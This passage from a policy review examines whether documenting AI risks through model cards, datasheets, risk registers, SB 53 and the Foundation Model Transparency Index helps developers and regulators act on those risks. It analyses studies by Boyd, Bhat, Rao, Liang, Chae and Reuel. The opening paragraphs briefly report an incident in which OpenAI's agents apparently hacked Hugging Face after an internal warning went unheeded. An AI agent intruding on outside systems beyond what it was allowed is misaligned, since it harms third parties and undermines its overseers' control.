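
This is good evidence for premise 1 in its ordinary sense, because somebody at OpenAI knew about the message board but the people who could have dealt with it did not. It also lends some support to premise 2. An entry in a shared risk register, with a named owner, might have brought the team's observation to the incident leaders' attention in July. But a phone call might have done the same, and the leaders might not have kept the tests switched off even if they had known. The company lacked a reliable way to pass knowledge between teams, and a public report would have been an indirect way to provide one.

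Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, so the warning in May was outside the scope of their review.

### The evidence dilemma

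Governments must also decide whether to wait for documented risks before regulating AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". Because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm.

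Singer and colleagues think that SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, can ease the dilemma. Legislators can require companies to disclose evidence now, give public bodies the power to check it, and write better rules later, without having to guess which limits AI will need in five years. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and adds that it should not be the last.

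That is close to the wording of the 2023 paper, but Singer and colleagues clearly mean the modest version, that the law's evidence will help policymakers make better decisions. They do not argue that every other measure must wait for that evidence. They also want California to act in several other ways, including by improving the testing of models and preparing for AI that automates AI research.

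Several people connected with the Carnegie report had a stake in its subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its authors, was also one of three leaders of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from which it takes its "trust but verify" approach. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the Carnegie report's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. The Carnegie report discloses both moves. They do not make its argument wrong, but readers should know about Cuéllar's part in both reports.

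The dilemma is worst for rules that are both burdensome and hard to undo. A statute that bans a kind of model, for example, may be hard to repeal if the danger proves imaginary. OpenAI's two-week pause was costly, but the company could end it at any time. Acting too early does much less harm where a government can make a precaution temporary, or let it lapse unless new evidence supports it.

### When "evidence first" becomes a reason to wait

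California has already seen a dispute over evidence of this kind. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on frontier AI. *California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that he called in his veto statement for regulation informed by empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. The veto led to an expert working group, then to the California Report and finally to SB 53, a pared-down successor that Newsom signed in September 2025. A supporter would say that the state used the year to gather evidence and pass a better law, while a critic would say that the delay left it with no law in the meantime and a weaker one at the end.

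Casper and colleagues see a pattern in arguments like Newsom's. They quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wanted to keep existing rules until people understood the "marginal risks" of AI, meaning the dangers it adds to those of other computer systems. His position turns the necessity claim into a demanding policy, because it requires someone to understand the risks, not just report them. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate position in a 2024 article, asking for a high standard of evidence only when a policy was "highly committal". This would allow lighter measures in the meantime.

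Casper and colleagues object that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A developer can easily test whether a model insults a particular group, but it is harder to detect the subtler associations that remain after training has removed the insults. A record of past safety can also mislead people about unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers had discounted the warnings partly because of those successes. A government that waits for documented harm will tend to neglect dangers that companies hide, that researchers cannot easily measure, or that have no precedent.

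Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have long used calls for more research as a delaying tactic. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign of denial and later described the demand for scientific proof as "a formula for inaction and delay". They add that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose.

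The history justifies suspicion, but it cannot settle the argument about AI, because an honest scientist may make the same argument as a tobacco company and may be right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues also quote, have an objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. They think estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are meaningless, because there are no past cases to check them against, and that policymakers should not act on such speculation. If they are right, the lack of data means that a government would be guessing if it imposed strict limits based on those estimates, and also if it assumed the risk was small.

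### Regulation that produces evidence

In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, though not always a decisive one. But it strengthens the case for a labelling rule, because the less people know about a product, the more they can gain from the label.

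They therefore propose 15 goals for regulation that governments could pursue without first deciding which AI risks are real. Nine are requirements to document something, such as a developer's internal risk assessments, its use of computing power or its procedures for shutting a model down. Others would make it harder for companies to treat the documents as a formality. Governments would receive the full documents and the public would get redacted versions. Courts could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors, so taking less care than the rest of the industry would be a legal risk. As of February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed, including the European Union, China and the United States, gave courts this role.

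They want these duties to be compulsory because companies have a reason to avoid writing risks down. They cite published legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. A careful company that records its doubts can therefore be worse off than a careless one that records nothing. If every developer has to keep the same records, none can gain an advantage by leaving risks unrecorded. Voluntary transparency cannot remove that advantage, and a company can use it to reveal only what reflects well on itself.

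This argument answers Casado's position without abandoning the need for evidence. If governments lack the information to regulate well, they have a reason to require it. On this argument, reporting is a sensible first step, but other measures don't have to wait for it. A state could require risk assessments and limit access to the most dangerous models in the same year.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the downside of extra paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the large risks that AI poses to society. Because the paperwork will not remove those risks, its downside should be compared with how much it reduces them, which they do not estimate. Their stronger argument is that large developers have already promised to do many of these things. That argument is weaker for small companies, although a law can exempt them by applying only above a certain level of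 computing power or revenue.

They also consider the fear that documentation rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this could happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to go further, and that a democracy should not need protection from information about the products it uses. The reply is sound, but it seems at least as likely that the documents would reveal a serious danger and the legislature would do nothing, or ask for another year of reports. None of the 15 goals commits a government to acting on what it learns. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that California's law falls far short, partly because it includes no requirement to mitigate a catastrophic risk.

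A month after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to require more than reporting. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. OpenAI had lobbied against the original law the year before. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would struggle to pay for them.

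## What writing risks down does to developers' work

The second premise is that keeping a structured record helps developers find risks they would miss if they relied on informal knowledge. If this is true, a team that fills in a model card records what it already knows, and somebody also notices a danger they would otherwise have overlooked.

Suppose the pharmacy chain makes its engineers complete a form that asks who could be harmed. One of them may notice for the first time that parents will ask the chatbot about sick children. She may then come to understand the problem, perhaps by finding that the model learned about ear infections from websites that sell homeopathic drops. She may write a paragraph about it, and she may change the chatbot, which is the only one of these steps that counts as mitigation. The steps don't always happen together. An engineer can notice a danger and say nothing,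 or copy a paragraph about children from another model's card without noticing anything.

There is little research on how writing risks down affects developers' work. Winecoff and Bogen found 37 documentation methods and 21 empirical studies, and they describe the evidence linking documentation directly to better governance as limited. Only eight of the 37 methods were proposed with any empirical evidence. Most inventors tested their format by filling it in themselves, which does not show how it would work for people who know or care less about it.

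### Noticing and understanding a risk

Gebru and colleagues hoped that datasheets would help people choose suitable data and reduce unwanted bias in the systems they trained on it. Boyd (2020) tested part of this in a University of Maryland doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, and published the experiment as an article in 2021. Boyd asked machine learning engineers to think aloud as they worked with an unfamiliar set of training data for facial recognition, and gave some of them a datasheet describing the data. Boyd found that the engineers with datasheets noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without.

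Mishra (2021), in student slides about the experiment, reports that there were 23 engineers and that all but one of those with a datasheet opened it. Winecoff and Bogen's summary is less favourable to datasheets, reporting that engineers without one often recognised ethical concerns once the researcher pressed them, and that engineers in both groups struggled to plan how to deal with the concerns they had noticed.

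Boyd divides ethical sensitivity into three activities: recognition (noticing a problem), particularisation (working out its details) and judgement (deciding what to do). Engineers with datasheets relied on them heavily for particularisation, so the experiment is evidence that datasheets help engineers understand problems as well as notice them. It offers much less evidence that they help with judgement. Boyd's next project was a digital guide to help engineers think through an ethical concern and find technical tools to address it, which they would not have needed if the datasheet had been enough.

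These results support a modest version of the second premise. Many of the engineers without a datasheet already knew enough to see the problem, and thought of it once the researcher asked them a question. A thoughtful colleague could have prompted them in the same way. But most engineers do not have a researcher there to question them, and a datasheet is a fairly easy substitute.

The engineers in Boyd's experiment read a datasheet but did not write one. The result therefore applies best to teams using someone else's data. It does not show whether people learn anything by describing data they compiled themselves.

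### Writing more about it

Under the model card proposal, developers should discuss ethical considerations, including the risks they foresee and how they have mitigated them. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, examined how fully developers do this. They collected 132 public documents: 50 model cards from Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub, 28 from companies, and 30 project descriptions that did not claim to be model cards. They checked each document against 22 yes-or-no questions. Only 35% of the documents discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% described a process for mitigating ethical problems. 32% named situations in which people should not use the model.

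Hugging Face labels each model's description "Model Card" and offers lessons on how to write one, but this seems to have achieved little. On average, its cards covered about as much as the project descriptions that never mentioned model cards, and only one of the 50 discussed bias or ethics. The cards from companies and GitHub covered more, but the developers who chose the format may already have been more conscientious.

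The checklist also recorded only whether a topic appeared, not whether the document dealt with it properly. In its ethics section, one company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model. A model can still infer race from a postcode, so a reader would need to know how the company had tested the model for bias.

Bhat and colleagues thought developers treated documentation as an afterthought, and built DocML, a tool to make it part of their daily work. Many data scientists write code in notebooks, documents that combine code with text and results. DocML shows the headings of a model card in a panel beside the notebook, explains what belongs under each, and links to good examples. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe, and warns users who try to export a card with empty sections.

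To test DocML, Bhat and colleagues recruited 16 people who had experience with notebooks and had shared at least one model. They randomly gave eight of them DocML, and told both groups about the model card proposal beforehand. Each participant received a notebook with an incomplete model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and improve the card, then another 20 to build a new model from the same data and update the card again.

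Three of the eight people using DocML wrote about ethics, while none of the eight without it did. One described how the model might affect two particular groups of people, and the other two recorded that it used race and ethnicity. Most of the DocML group also read the tool's explanations of the sections, especially those on fairness and on the model's limits. But DocML did not help people find the planted errors. The group using it corrected nine in total, and the control group corrected ten.

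With so few participants, the difference in writing about ethics could easily be luck. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics in either group, a random split would have put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task. Without that participant, two of the seven people in the DocML group wrote about ethics and none of the eight in the other group did, a difference that would happen by chance one time in five.

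Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory session is a poor test of reminders, because they had just reminded everybody about model cards. DocML may therefore have looked less useful than it would in an office where nobody had mentioned model cards for months. The study also compared what participants wrote and where they directed their attention, but did not measure whether they made the models fairer. A participant who recorded the use of race but left it in the model could still have counted as a success for the tool.

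### Changing a decision

Rao and colleagues asked people to make decisions using risk reports, including some drafted by their tool, RiskRAG. In the first study, 50 developers wrote an email asking a manager to approve a language model for a recruitment chatbot. They used either the risk sections of an ordinary model card or a RiskRAG report, and rated that report on a five-point scale. They then read and rated a report of the other kind.

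The developers rated RiskRAG 4.46 on average for the range of risks it covered, against 3.40 for the ordinary cards, and 4.08 against 3.08 for the clarity of its mitigation advice. They did not find it significantly easier to understand or more relevant to the task. Overall, 74% preferred it. The study measured opinions of the reports, which give some indication of whether developers would read them. It did not measure whether the emails described the risks any better.

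A second study examined the reasoning of 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 people who worked in media. Each participant first used short descriptions to choose between two models for captioning photographs and between another two for transcribing broadcasts. They then read about a real incident, such as a system labelling a Black couple as gorillas, together with either the risk sections of an ordinary card or a RiskRAG report. They could then change their minds, and had to explain their final choice.

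Three of the paper's authors scored the explanations by counting the risks and mitigations in each and rating the quality of the argument. With RiskRAG, developers did significantly better on all three measures. Designers named more risks and argued better, while the improvement among media workers was not statistically significant. The better arguments are encouraging, but the counts are harder to interpret because RiskRAG reports list mitigations, so participants could mention more of them by repeating what they had read.

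After reading RiskRAG reports, 82% of the 38 developers changed their choice of model, compared with 76% after reading ordinary cards, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, and media workers showed no such increase. Rao and colleagues report no statistical test of these differences. They chose pairs of models with similar strengths and risks, so there was no correct answer, and changing a choice was not necessarily an improvement.

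Developers and media workers were significantly less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell more with RiskRAG, but not significantly more. Rao and colleagues attribute the larger fall to more cautious thinking.

| Study | Noticing | Understanding | Writing | Changing the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Yes: how early and how often engineers raised problems | Yes: how they worked out the details | No | No |
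| Bhat and colleagues, DocML | Only indirectly, through what people read and wrote | No | Yes: what they added to the card | No |
| Rao and colleagues, first study | No | Only readers' opinions of the reports | No | No |
| Rao and colleagues, second study | Only indirectly, through the risks people named | Yes: quality of the argument | Yes: risks and mitigations in the explanation | No, though participants could choose another model |

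The second RiskRAG study comes closest to testing mitigation, because a developer who rejects an unsuitable model reduces a risk. But its participants made hypothetical choices in an online survey, and none had to persuade a manager to accept the delay or expense of switching models.

Some evidence from outside these experiments does connect documentation with changes to a product. Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which documenting data helped teams discuss what gender means and agree on how to label it in their datasets. This changed the training data, since labels affect what a model learns. They also describe a study of an organisation that put everyone into one of several separate racial categories, even though its staff recognised that racial identity is complicated. The researchers concluded that business demands largely determined how the organisation documented its data. Filling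 in forms about race would not have given the organisation's engineers the authority to change the categories.

### Why teams skip or rush the work

Companies rarely reward documentation unless a regulation or a client requires it. According to the studies Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, practitioners believe that building products helps their evaluations and promotions more than documentation does. The people who write the documents are often not the ones who benefit from them. An engineer may spend an afternoon describing a dataset so that a colleague in another department can avoid a mistake next year, and receive no credit for it.

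In early trials of one detailed format for documenting data, practitioners needed two to three hours to complete it, not counting time spent gathering the information. This is reasonable for one dataset, but a company with 500 datasets would need 1,000 to 1,500 hours, some of which its staff might otherwise have spent fixing problems.

People documenting a system under pressure copy text from earlier projects, even when it describes a different system, and leave questions blank when the answers would take effort to find. They also record what they expect to need themselves and leave out what a newcomer would need. If they put off the writing until the end, they forget why they made particular choices. Bhat and colleagues and Winecoff and Bogen therefore recommend writing the document during development. Writing early also gives a team that finds a fault time to redesign the system before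 release instead of rushing out a patch.

Developers sometimes omit risks for reasons other than laziness. Some feel unqualified to speculate about how strangers will use their model. Others worry that a list of known problems will give readers a false sense of security by implying that somebody has dealt with everything else. Winecoff and Bogen suggest that some may also want to avoid personal blame, or fear legal trouble and bad publicity if outsiders see the document.

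An empty risk section therefore does not prove that the team noticed nothing. Developers may know more about their models' faults than public documents suggest, and counting the words on a card cannot show whether they were unaware of a fault or wary of disclosing it. Staff would probably record more of what they know in a private risk register than on a public card, at least where they trust that nobody will use their entries against them.

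Some developers do lack the knowledge. Winecoff and Bogen report that practitioners often misunderstand how bias can affect their work, and so write that it is not relevant. A heading marked "bias" is not much help to someone who thinks the word refers only to openly prejudiced data. The second premise is weakest here, because a form can remind people of what they know but cannot replace training. The 16 developers in Rao and colleagues' design sessions said they usually concentrated on the technical parts of a model's documentation and overlooked the risks. They also said well-described examples inspired them, which suggests that good content can teach people something a blank form cannot.

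### When a machine writes the draft

Developers could fill in a risk section without much thought long before language models could do it for them. Rao and colleagues examined about 461,000 model cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 and found that only 14% had a section related to risk. Of those sections, 96% were exact copies of 2,672 originals. Some copying is reasonable, because many models are variants of the same parent and share its faults. But a developer who pastes in the parent's risk section learns nothing about the effects of their own changes.

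Automatic drafting could make this problem better or worse. Winecoff and Bogen point out that software can extract facts such as a dataset's size or a model's settings from the code and keep them up to date, but it cannot extract a team's reasons for choosing one source of data over another. Some experts want people to complete even the automatable parts by hand, because they expect the effort to make people think. Winecoff and Bogen recommend automating the routine facts and leaving selected questions of judgement to people. They also warn that an error in an automated process can reappear with every update. But busy staff who have to do everything by hand may build their own automatic shortcuts, which nobody checks.

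RiskRAG automates part of the judgement as well. Rao and colleagues compared its output with the human-written risk sections of 215 popular model cards. With the settings they chose, it recovered 75% of the risks on those cards. Only 20% of the risks it produced matched any on the cards, but when Rao and colleagues checked the results for the ten most downloaded models by hand, they judged most of the additional risks relevant. For one of Google's text models, RiskRAG added the risks of false statements, malicious use and racial stereotypes, which the original card had not mentioned.

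A machine draft can therefore reveal risks that a developer has missed, as the second premise requires, even if the developer has not thought about risks at all. But the draft depends on other people having done so, because RiskRAG draws on the 2,672 original risk sections and on 649 recorded incidents. If developers stopped writing original sections because a tool could supply them, the tool would have less and less material on new kinds of model.

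Whether automated drafting preserves the benefit of writing risks down depends on whether that benefit was meant for readers or writers. Readers can gain from a report that no person drafted, since the developers and designers in the second RiskRAG study argued better with machine-drafted reports than with ordinary model cards. Neither RiskRAG study could measure the effect on writers, because the participants read finished reports and did not draft or correct any. If writers learn mainly from having to answer difficult questions, a tool that answers for them may remove most of the benefit. DocML warned people about empty sections, but those warnings would not appear if a tool had already filled the sections.

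Automation also makes it harder to tell whether anyone has thought about the risks. A machine-drafted card could cover every topic on Bhat and colleagues' checklist before any engineer has read it. This would look like a great improvement on the 35% of documents that discussed ethics, but the models might be no safer.

Correcting a machine's draft takes some thought, but it is easier to spot an irrelevant risk on a list than to notice a missing one. A team could guard against this by writing its own list before reading the machine's. This would give up some of the time that automation saves, but the team would still have to think about the risks itself, and it could then compare the two lists to see what it had missed.

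## What published risk documents contain and leave out

Premise 3 is that publication informs people who can act on a risk and would not otherwise know about it. A document can inform them only about the risks it contains. If the pharmacy chain publishes a report on its chatbot but leaves out the ear drops, a parent who reads it learns nothing about the danger and may trust the chatbot more than before.

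A report is complete if it includes the important risks, faithful if it describes them truthfully, and checkable if an outsider could verify both. A report can have one of these qualities without the others. The pharmacy's assessors got 6 bad answers in 80 attempts, so the chatbot answered acceptably 92.5% of the time. Suppose the chain then asks the chatbot 120 easy questions about opening hours, gets 120 correct answers, and publishes a combined figure of 97%. The arithmetic is right, but readers will get a false idea of how well the chatbot handles medicines, and they cannot detect this unless the chain also publishes the questions.

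Researchers know much more about how complete risk documents are than about how accurate they are, because they can measure completeness by reading the documents. To check accuracy, they would have to repeat the tests or see the company's own records.

### Model cards before ChatGPT

Bhat and colleagues read 132 documents by hand. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) used software to analyse all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022. Only about 43% of the site's 74,970 models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

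| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were far more willing to describe how they had built a model than what was wrong with it. The software identified sections by keywords, so the table shows only that a section existed, and many sections were weak. Fewer than a third of the limitations sections discussed flaws in the data, and a similar share discussed flaws in the model. Only 8.1% of the sections on a model's uses warned against particular misuses. Evaluation sections tended to give one average score for a whole test set, which can hide unequal error rates like those Gebru and colleagues described.

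Model-building software automatically wrote 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact. Without those sections, well under 1% of the model cards would have covered the subject. Emissions figures are the kind of routine fact that Winecoff and Bogen recommend reporting automatically.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards affect how people use models. They chose 42 popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, averaging 40 minutes per card. They added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next, and picked 92 similar models as a control group. They then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and subtracted the change in the control group from the change among the models with new cards.

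In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group did not change significantly. In the first and larger batch, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group, so the cards appear to have made no difference. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this is unconvincing because Thanksgiving fell on November 24 that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the control models went through the same holiday.

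Even a reliable 29% increase in downloads would measure attention rather than safety. A card with good instructions may attract users because it makes the model easier to run. A card that worked as a warning might reduce downloads, for instance by persuading a hospital to choose something else. If the model is hazardous, more downloads could mean more harm. The trial did not record what people did with the models, so it cannot show which of these happened.

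### Open-weight models in 2026

By January 2026, 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had model cards, according to Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found safety-specific information for 376 models, though it was often buried in general instructions.

These are open-weight models, so anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The developer cannot monitor the copies or withdraw them if somebody finds a fault. A company that builds a product on such a model may get all its safety information from the card, so an omission matters more than it would for a model the developer runs on its own computers.

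Chae and colleagues searched the documentation for keywords from a US government list of AI risks. They found terms related to information security for 288 models, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256, and to harmful bias for 183. These counts probably overstate how much risk information the documentation contains. A model could be counted among the 256 because its developer wrote that users must not make chemical weapons, even if the developer had tested nothing.

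The paper also criticizes safety sections for often giving a general disclaimer, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining how the developer tested the model, what went wrong, or under what conditions. An engineer cannot tell from this whether the model produces such content in response to an ordinary question or only after a long role-play. Such a card passes a simple test of completeness because it mentions the risk, but it doesn't identify a specific problem the engineer could fix.

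The cards also tend to omit whether a model was trained on text or feedback generated by another model. Developers often train models this way, and the new model can pick up the older one's behavior, including what it refuses to do. Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose such training in any standard form. If the pharmacy's model had been trained this way on output from one that recommended homeopathy, the pharmacy would have no reason to look for the problem until a customer encountered it.

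Within the 500 models, popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords the documentation contained. Liang and colleagues found that the most popular models had fuller cards, but they compared the top 100 with everything on the site, including thousands of hobby projects. Among models that are already popular, the amount of safety documentation depended mainly on the developer. Meta and Google used many more of the keywords than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. The weak link with popularity is discouraging for anyone who hopes that users will choose models for their good documentation.

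Chae and colleagues propose a safety card on which developers would list the models that influenced theirs and describe failures they had observed under realistic misuse. They would combine it with an acceptable-use policy and a licence that makes the policy binding. They accept that developers would still be describing their own products, but think selective disclosure would be harder if all three documents had to be consistent. That seems optimistic, because the policy and licence govern what users do, so a card could leave out a failed test and still be consistent with both.

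### Silence about social impacts

Keyword searches cannot distinguish a test result from a passing mention, so some researchers read the documents and grade them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored what developers had published with 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, giving each release 0 to 3 on seven subjects. A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, 1 meant a vague statement (such as that the model can exhibit bias), 2 meant a concrete result, and 3 meant a result with enough detail to interpret it.

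| Subject | Releases that reported no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of people who label data and moderate content | 91.9% |
| Privacy and data protection | 82.8% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65.1% |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% |
| Financial costs | 53.8% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% |

Half of the releases contained nothing of substance even on the best-covered subject. The seven subjects are all social impacts and exclude others that matter, such as biological weapons. Anthropic averaged 0.51 across the seven, well below Google's 1.30, but these scores don't measure how fully either company reports catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

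Reporting on the environment has become much worse, with the average score falling from 2.25 for releases in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias has also declined, though less steadily. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its earlier models, including the first two versions of Llama, but only vague statements for its latest release in the study. The average for all developers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Each quarter contains only a few models, so one or two careful companies can change the average a lot.

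Reuel and colleagues also collected 248 sources that appeared after release, mostly from outsiders. Independent evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, and developers' own reports averaged 0.77. The comparison favors outsiders. A research paper on bias is in the collection because it tests for bias, whereas a developer gets a zero for every subject it ignores. Still, outsiders fill some of the gaps, since anyone with access to a model can check its answers for stereotypes. They can't use those answers to find out what the company paid its content moderators, and the collection contains no independent evaluation of the moderators' working conditions.

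### How the Transparency Index works

The best-known measure of openness among AI companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can build many products on. A company earns one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about its main model. In the 2025 edition, 34 of these concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

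For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. They discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. Each company could then correct the record or publish more, which raised scores by nearly ten points on average.

| Edition | Average score | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information |
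|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 10 | The original 100 | Public material that the researchers collected |
| 2024 | 58 | 14 | The same 100 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| 2025 | 41 | 13 | 55 new, 36 adapted, 9 unchanged | Seven company reports, and six that the researchers compiled |

The rise in 2024 was a gain in public knowledge, but the index caused much of it. Companies could earn points by publishing facts for the first time in the reports they submitted, and each did so for an average of 16.6 indicators. That is fairly good evidence that companies will disclose more if somebody asks them specific questions and publishes a ranking.

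The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, partly because the researchers made many questions stricter. A company could once earn a point by loosely describing what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it deliberately developed in the later stages of training. The researchers also added companies that scored poorly, such as xAI with 14 points. These additions don't explain the whole fall, because scores also fell at six companies that were in both editions: by 37 points at Mistral, 29 at Meta, 14 at OpenAI, 6 at Google, 5 at Anthropic and 2 at Amazon. Under the new questions, a company's score could drop even if it had published just as much as before. Mistral and Anthropic had also stopped submitting reports.

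The averages therefore don't show that transparency fell by 17 points. Better evidence of a decline is that companies stopped publishing specific facts they used to disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. It was still one of the three highest scorers.

The score measures disclosure, so a high score does not show that a model is safe. A company that published terrible results from a safety test would earn as many points as one that published excellent results. Every indicator is worth one point, whether it covers an organisation chart or an evaluation of the model's risks before release. The two groups of indicators on risks and on mitigations built into the model total only ten points, so a company could miss all ten and still score 90. In some cases, a company can earn a point by explaining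 that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

IBM scored 95 points in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, which reflects how unusually open it was about its Granite model. The score does not show that Granite is less dangerous than Claude or Gemini. A low score does not prove that a model is dangerous either, although it leaves outsiders with less evidence that the model is safe.

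### How far a reader can follow a company's reasoning

The individual indicators are more informative than the totals. To judge a risk, a reader needs to know what the company was worried about, what its tests found, what level of risk it would accept, and whether its safeguards work. Wan and colleagues counted how many of the 13 companies disclosed each of these.

| Information disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
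|---|---|
| The risks the company considered | 9 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high | 7 |
| Mitigations added in the later stages of training | 8 |
| Which risk each mitigation is meant to reduce | 5 |
| Test results showing how well the mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the tests of mitigations | 0 |

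At least five companies named the risks they had considered but did not publish adequate test results for those risks when they released the model. At least three published a threshold without results to compare with it. By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published results from capability tests.

The figures on mitigation are the most relevant to the 2023 claim that reporting comes before remedies. Eight companies listed their remedies, but only three published evidence that the remedies worked. Like the yes-or-no column in Sherman and Eisenberg's risk profiles, a list of remedies alone doesn't show a customer how well any of them works.

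### Developers' reasons for omissions

To find out why developers leave subjects out, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that build models. One said companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures, or are required by regulation. The same person said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said the environment had become a touchy subject, so companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing.

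Other interviewees gave more innocent reasons. They said that many social impacts had no good tests, new tests took a long time to design, and their organisations lacked the staff. Sensitive content got more attention partly because it is easier to define and measure, and partly because companies fear being embarrassed by a model that produces hate speech.

A lack of good tests could plausibly excuse companies' silence about privacy, since it is difficult to find out which personal details a model has memorised. It does not explain why companies stopped reporting environmental impacts that they had reported in 2022. Reuel and colleagues conclude that some gaps reflect real difficulty and others a choice. They attribute the silence about data workers to difficulty, but part of it may be a choice, because a company can find out what its contractors pay moderators more easily than what its model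 has memorised.

The interviews covered few people, and hardly any from outside Europe and North America, so they cannot show how common each motive is. But the interviewees spoke anonymously, and some of their answers reflected badly on their own industry, which makes their accounts more believable.

Wan and colleagues suggest further reasons why companies leave information out, inferred from the pattern of scores rather than from what companies have admitted. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their training data. Companies may treat their computing resources as a competitive secret. Describing a model's risks could also help customers sue if those risks harm them, a problem Casper and colleagues found in published legal advice.

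Companies can be open despite these pressures. IBM earned every point for disclosing upstream resources such as data and computing power, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. The three highest scorers in the 2025 index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, although one company that refused to take part argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for such firms.

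### Tracing a claim to its evidence

A complete report may still be wrong, and readers are unlikely to notice unless it shows how the writers reached their results. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present an online tool they built to show where published test results lack this information. It is separate from the 2025 EvalCards format. The team reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations, then used these sources to list what should accompany a result, from the test's purpose and design to how it was run, analysed and published.

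Earlier formats covered only parts of this information. Reuel and colleagues compare their tool, Evaluation Cards, with 15 others, including STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting evaluations. They classify STREAM as partly covering what a test report should contain, but not the records of individual test runs or the background of the test. Evaluation Cards collect all three from existing sources, so developers do not have to fill in another form. The tool then counts blank fields, shows whether a result came from the developer or an outsider, and flags missing settings and disagreements between sources.

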